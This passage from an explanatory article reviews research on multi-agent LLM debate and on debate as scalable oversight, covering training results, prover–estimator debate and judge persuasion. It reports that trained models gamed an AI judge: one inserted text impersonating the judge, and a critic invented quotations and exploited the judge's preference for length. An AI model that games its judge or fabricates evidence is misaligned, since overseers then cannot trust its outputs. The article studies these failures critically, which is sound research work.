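The third response makes a worthless objection and gets the same reward as the first two. The fourth identifies the real mistake but makes an error in its own calculation, and is the only one penalised. Over many problems, sound objections should lead to right answers more often, so training should still favour them on average. But it will also favour any shortcut that works as often. Liu and colleagues guarded against one shortcut by randomising the order of the two responses. The most common answer is usually more likely to be right than the other, so a model that always saw it first could have learned to pick the first response without reading either.

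Their own measurements suggest that the reward improved answers more than criticism. They had another model rate the critiques that Qwen3-4B wrote with and without debate training:

| Quality of the critique | Maximum | Without debate training | With debate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the real disagreement | 2 | 1.02 | 1.11 |
| Is correct | 3 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Points to specific steps | 2 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
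| Engages with peers and revises sensibly | 2 | 0.68 | 0.84 |

Critiques became more specific, but their correctness rose by only 0.1 on a three-point scale. On AIME 2024, critique correctness hardly changed (0.46 to 0.47), while the rate of helpful flips (corrected answers) more than doubled, from 4.7% to 10.7%. As with Zhu and colleagues' trained agents, these agents may have corrected more answers because they solved the problem better on a second attempt. Liu and colleagues report no test in which the trained model revises its answer alone.

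Rewarding sound criticism directly would require a person or program to assess each objection. In mathematics, a program could check individual steps. In other fields, a judge would usually do this, and the judge's mistakes would shape what the model learns.

### Unfamiliar tasks and partners

Training on problems with checkable answers is most useful if the skill carries over to problems without them. Liu and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained models on common sense, medicine, choosing plausible continuations of a passage and predicting which of two replies people would prefer. Average accuracy after debate was 73.8%, compared with 70.7% without debate training. Most of this improvement came before the models debated, as training raised accuracy in the opening vote from 71.9% to 73.6%. Debate then added only 0.2 points, so the models had become better at answering, but their ability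 to gain from debate barely carried over. On summaries of news articles, which have no single right answer, scores fell after each of the two exchanges, with or without debate training.

Srivastava and colleagues report wider transfer. Models trained on GSM8K gained an average of 2.5 points on hard science questions and 1.7 on CommonsenseQA, although the smallest model lost 2.2 points on CommonsenseQA. Models trained on GSM-Plus gained an average of 3.7 points on GSM8K, but this is weaker evidence of transfer because GSM-Plus consists of altered GSM8K problems. Its training pool has 10,552 questions, eight times the 1,319 in the GSM8K test set, which suggests that the models were trained on variations of the test questions.

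Models with self-debate training kept their lead when each agent read only some of the others' responses, when one central agent combined the responses, and when the team mixed different models. A team of three Qwen3-4B agents and two Qwen2.5-3B agents scored 55.4% after debate if all five had debate training and 52.4% if none had. Debating added 5.0 points to the score of the team with debate training and 2.5 points to the score of the team without it.

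Working with untrained partners is a harder test for a trained agent. A team of three trained Qwen3-4B agents and two untrained copies of the same model scored 56.9%, slightly below the 57.7% scored by five trained copies. The exchange added 2.9 points to the mixed team's score and 3.5 to the fully trained team's. But all the partners were small Qwen models trained on the same mathematics problems, so these results don't show how a trained agent would respond to a stronger model from another company or to one that argues persuasively for a wrong answer.

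## Debate before a judge, where exposing an error is rewarded

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two models to argue against each other before a judge who knows less than they do. A debater wins by exposing an error in its opponent's case, so this rewards checking even if nobody knows the right answer. Rewarding a model for its final answer, by contrast, requires problems with known answers and can reward a bad objection. Debate was meant to let people supervise AI systems on questions too hard for them to judge unaided, a problem that researchers now call scalable oversight. Later experiments support the idea in some settings but also show debaters learning to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

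### How the game works

1. Two debaters read a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. The judge reads the debate and picks a winner.
4. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and training makes each of them better at winning.

The design rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of how many primes there are below 1,024. The answer is 172, but one debater, Alice, says 173. She must then split her total between the lower and upper halves of the range, and she answers 97 and 76. The judge checks only that these add up to 173. Her opponent, Bob, knows that the upper half contains 75 primes, so he disputes that half. Alice must split her 76 in the same way, and Bob again picks the half with the extra prime.

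After ten divisions, a single number is left, such as 1,001, and Alice has to claim that it is prime. The judge divides it by 7 and Bob wins. The judge never learns that the answer is 172. If Alice had told the truth, every division would have been correct and Bob would have had nothing to attack.

In theory, debate lets a judge settle much harder problems. With only one debater, an efficient judge can settle only problems whose solutions are quick to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues treat this result as an analogy, because real models don't play perfectly.

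Irving and colleagues ran one experiment, using images of handwritten digits. Two agents argued about which digit an image showed by revealing single pixels to a judge that saw nothing else. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The agents could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them. The researchers stress that debate works only if debaters can't fake the evidence they reveal.

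### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob wins the debate about primes because he can tell which half is wrong. He couldn't do this if he faced the obfuscated-argument problem, which Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest debater builds a case that must contain a flaw, but neither side can locate it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Alice claims that a very long number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that she is wrong, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. Alice divides the smaller numbers into ranges, then into ever smaller ranges, and claims that none of them contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but her opponent, Bob, soon has to guess which. If he guesses wrong, he loses the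 debate, even though both debaters know that Alice's original claim is false.

An earlier solution required debaters to write out their whole argument in a form a person could check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) showed that an honest debater can then win with a realistic amount of computation. But this requirement gives up the main attraction of the original game, which is that the judge sees only the part of the argument in dispute.

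### Prover–estimator debate

The 2025 design no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. He only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true.

1. Alice, the prover, says whether a claim is true. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that it is.
2. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims that would settle it. She also says whether Bob's probability was too low, too high or about right.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
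4. The system works out what these new probabilities imply about the original claim. If they differ from Bob's first estimate in the direction that Alice predicted, she gains and Bob loses. If they differ in the other direction, she loses and Bob gains.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it with higher stakes.
6. Once the remaining claim is simple enough, a person decides whether it is true.

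In the last step, Alice's reward is

$$\delta\,(v - \hat{p}),$$

where $v$ is 1 if the person finds the claim true and 0 if not, $\hat{p}$ is Bob's probability, and $\delta$ is 1 if Alice said it was too low, −1 if she said it was too high and 0 otherwise.

Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten subclaims. Exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0. He gives each subclaim a probability of 0.9 and says that exactly one of them is false, which is consistent with his first estimate. Alice picks a subclaim for a person to judge and says that 0.9 was too low. Nine times out of ten the subclaim is true and she gains 0.1, but otherwise she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. Calling the estimate too high would do no better. Her only other reward is a small one at the start for agreeing with Bob's first estimate, so she would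 have done better to admit that the claim was false.

Bob could use the same tactic against a true argument by casting a little doubt on every subclaim. The design therefore assumes stability, which means that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$, where $\rho$ is fairly small. An argument with ten steps that must all hold has a $\rho$ of 10, so a 5% doubt about each step can become a 50% doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast such delicate arguments with a conclusion that rests on most of the scientific literature. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies find this has a $\rho$ of 4, so a 5% doubt about each study becomes at most a 20% doubt about the claim.

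Alice also has to know the answer to every subclaim she relies on. If her only arguments are unstable, she can lose even when she is right. False arguments lose whether or not they are stable, so the design rejects some true conclusions in order to keep out false ones.

The proof has practical limits too. Bob's computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each step, so Alice can use only a few at a time. The July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability. Guan and Hou describe their experiment in *When Debate Fails* as the first to train language models under this protocol from start to finish. Although they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory, their subtitle calls it a study of "incentive misalignment".

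### Hidden texts and checked quotations

Many experiments on debate give the debaters information that the judge lacks. The debaters read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and argue for opposite answers to a question about it. The judge hasn't read the story and would be right half the time by guessing. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael explains that debaters can use certified quotations, which give the judge some ground truth. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

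Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested 23 configurations of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and Mixtral in this setting. They ranked the debaters by how often they won, then had each one debate a copy of itself. Debates between more persuasive models led to more accurate verdicts. Persuasiveness helped debaters more when they argued for the right answer than for the wrong one. Human judges were also more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

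Some of this benefit comes from showing the judge parts of a text that it couldn't otherwise see. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested questions with no hidden text, and on those, debate did not consistently beat a judge that answered directly.

Checking quotations stops debaters from inventing evidence, but they can still quote a real sentence out of context. An opponent who has read the same text can point this out. The check is also less useful when the dispute is about reasoning, because there may be no source to quote.

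### Calm truth against confident falsehood

The main objection to these debates is that the judge rewards whatever persuades it, which may not be the truth. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) tested this with five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. One copy of a model calmly explained the right answer to a TruthfulQA question. Another argued forcefully for a wrong answer and was told to admit no doubt. A third copy read both arguments in random order, chose one and rated its confidence. Each side spoke once, with a word limit that ranged from 30 to 300.

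The judges sometimes chose the falsehood, often with high confidence. Agarwal and Khanna measure this by weighting each wrong choice by the judge's confidence $c_i$:

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i\,\mathbb{1}[\text{the judge chose the falsehood}]}{\sum_i c_i}.$$

If a judge is wrong on three questions out of ten with a confidence of 0.9, and right on the other seven with a confidence of 0.6, its error rate is 30%, but weighting by confidence raises it to 39%. For most models, the weighted rate was lowest when each side had 90 to 120 words. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that shorter answers leave out too much detail, while longer ones give the confident debater more room for rhetoric.

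The experiment can't show how many of the errors came from persuasion. One question asks for a Spanish football club that plays in white and black, helped to found La Liga and has a name beginning with "Real". The right answer is Real Unión, but the persuasive agent argued for Real Madrid, which a small model might well choose without any argument. To isolate the effect of tone, the experiment would need judges that saw only the two answers, or debates in which both sides argued in the same style.

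It also tests only part of Irving and colleagues' proposal, because the honest side couldn't reply to the falsehood and neither side was trained to expose errors. But it shows why a judge shouldn't treat a confident tone as evidence.

### Competition or collaboration

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* that the problem is the incentive to win. A debater rewarded only for winning will say whatever helps its side, true or false. A judge that expects this may ignore both debaters, which leaves neither with a reason to say anything informative. Game theorists call this outcome a babbling equilibrium. Competition alone therefore can't guarantee a better verdict, although it may still produce one, as it did for Khan and colleagues.

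Their alternative is collaborative debate. The agents still hold different positions, but their prompts tell them to supply missing evidence, concede correct points and look for weaknesses in their own claims. A program checks that the agents' quotations match the source exactly.

Chen and colleagues also prove that collaboration does at least as well as competition, but they compare the best equilibrium of the collaborative game with the worst of the competitive one. They also assume that collaborating agents want to inform the judge, which designers can request in a prompt but can't ensure.

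In their main experiments, two models debated whether a response from GPT-4 contained an error, and the first also acted as judge. The tasks were writing maths problems, verifying facts and deciding whether questions had answers. The table gives average F2 scores over ten runs. The consensus-seeking version is based on Du and colleagues' plain debate.

| Debaters | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
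|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Competitive debate scored 10 to 38 points below the better model working alone. Collaborative debate scored two to three points above the better model for three pairs of models, but 1.5 points below it when GPT-4o-mini worked with the much weaker Mistral. Collaborative debate also did better than voting that used more computation. Repeated votes from GPT-4o-mini and Llama levelled off at about 82, even with 28 calls per response.

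The F2 score exaggerates some of these differences because it penalises a missed error more than a false alarm. If half the responses contained errors, a judge that flagged every response would score 83.3, about the same as the best result in the table. Competitive debate scored badly mainly because it made judges miss errors. But it did worse than the better model on F1 too, which weights missed errors and false alarms equally, so the metric doesn't explain the whole loss.

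These results are evidence against telling ordinary models to compete, but weaker evidence against the original proposal. Irving and colleagues wanted to train debaters until they were good at exposing lies, and to have a separate judge decide. In these experiments, the debaters had no such training, and one of them was also the judge. On GSM8K, where the models already did well, collaboration made no difference. With 16 calls per question, it scored 90.6%, while a vote among answers from Qwen2.5-7B alone scored 90.8%.

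### Training debaters to convince a judge

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first to show that training debaters to win can improve the judge's verdicts on questions about texts the judge cannot see. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such training can also improve the debater's own answers. A model roughly in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash solved hard mathematics problems as "Alice" and criticised the solutions as "Bob".

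A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each exchange and decided eight times whether Alice's answer was right. If six of the eight verdicts favored Alice, she earned 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25. The judge had no answer key and received no training. Kenton and colleagues used the known answers only to measure the results, and compared debate with training Alice to convince the same judge without a critic.

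| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems (%) |
|---|---|
| Alice and the judge | 72.6 |
| Alice, Bob and the judge | 74.7 |
| Rewards based on known answers | 77.3 |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with known answers. Its larger benefit was keeping accuracy close to its peak later in training. When Alice trained without Bob, the judge approved more and more of her solutions while fewer of them were right, a failure known as reward hacking. She had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and about 90% of her solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. Stable accuracy matters because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has started to fall and training should stop.

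Some of this stability may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues reduced the learning rate by a factor of four for debate and used only half of each batch to train Alice to solve problems. They don't report a run without Bob at the same reduced rate, so it's unclear how much slower training alone delays reward hacking. Debate's two-point lead in peak accuracy is based on four debate runs and three runs without Bob. They estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because answers to the same problem aren't independent.

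Bob's behavior shows the difference between exposing an error and persuading a judge that there is one. He got a higher reward whenever the judge rejected Alice's solution, even if it was right. His prompt usually told him to confirm correct solutions, but by the end of training he rarely did. He often pointed out real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but he also quibbled about the wording of problems. In early trials without a word limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favored long responses. Limits of 50 to 150 words fixed this but left Bob little room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them.

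Bob also invented quotations when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting its response to 50 words. A program that compared his quotations with Alice's solution could have caught the invented ones, as such programs do in debates about hidden texts, but not his exaggerated objections to sentences she had actually written.

The judge seems to be the limiting factor. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained Bob with known answers, and Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. But Bob improved only slowly when the reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or that the judge stuck too closely to its first opinion.

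### Cross-examination and better judges

Letting Alice reply could protect the judge from a misleading critic. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, adding a rebuttal from Alice made the verdicts more reliable and raised Alice's accuracy almost to its level with the normal judge and no rebuttal. The rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge. Alice also learned to argue poorly in her rebuttals, using capital letters and accusing Bob.

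*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found no benefit from rebuttals on coding and logic problems. Most of the improvement came from the critic's opening position. One possible explanation is that the debates took place at test time, and rebuttals matter mainly against critics that have learned to mislead a weak judge.

Prover–estimator debate uses a stricter form of cross-examination. In the last step, Alice has to give the disputed facts again without seeing the rest of the debate, so she can't adjust her answers to suit the argument she has been making. Kenton and colleagues did not question their debaters this way.

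A better judge helps only within limits. Elasky and colleagues found that debate improved verdicts only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A judge as good as the critic has little to learn from it. The same researchers also report in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) that debate beat consultancy only if the judge's ability was above a certain threshold. Pairs that met this condition included Claude Opus 4.6 as debater with Opus 4.5 as judge, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash.

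People may gain more from debate than models do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people. Each person chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy did not improve accuracy, which was 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

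Debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain than it seems. The people who read debates started ten points lower, so they had more room to improve. The percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, which makes the nine-point difference in final accuracy only about 1.2 standard errors. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

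Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. A weighted vote among human judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest result of any human panel, but no method of combining AI judges significantly improved their accuracy.

When several copies of one model discussed a verdict, outnumbered judges switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, even when the judges that were right had been more confident. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern, so designers who want AI judges to deliberate should use different models.
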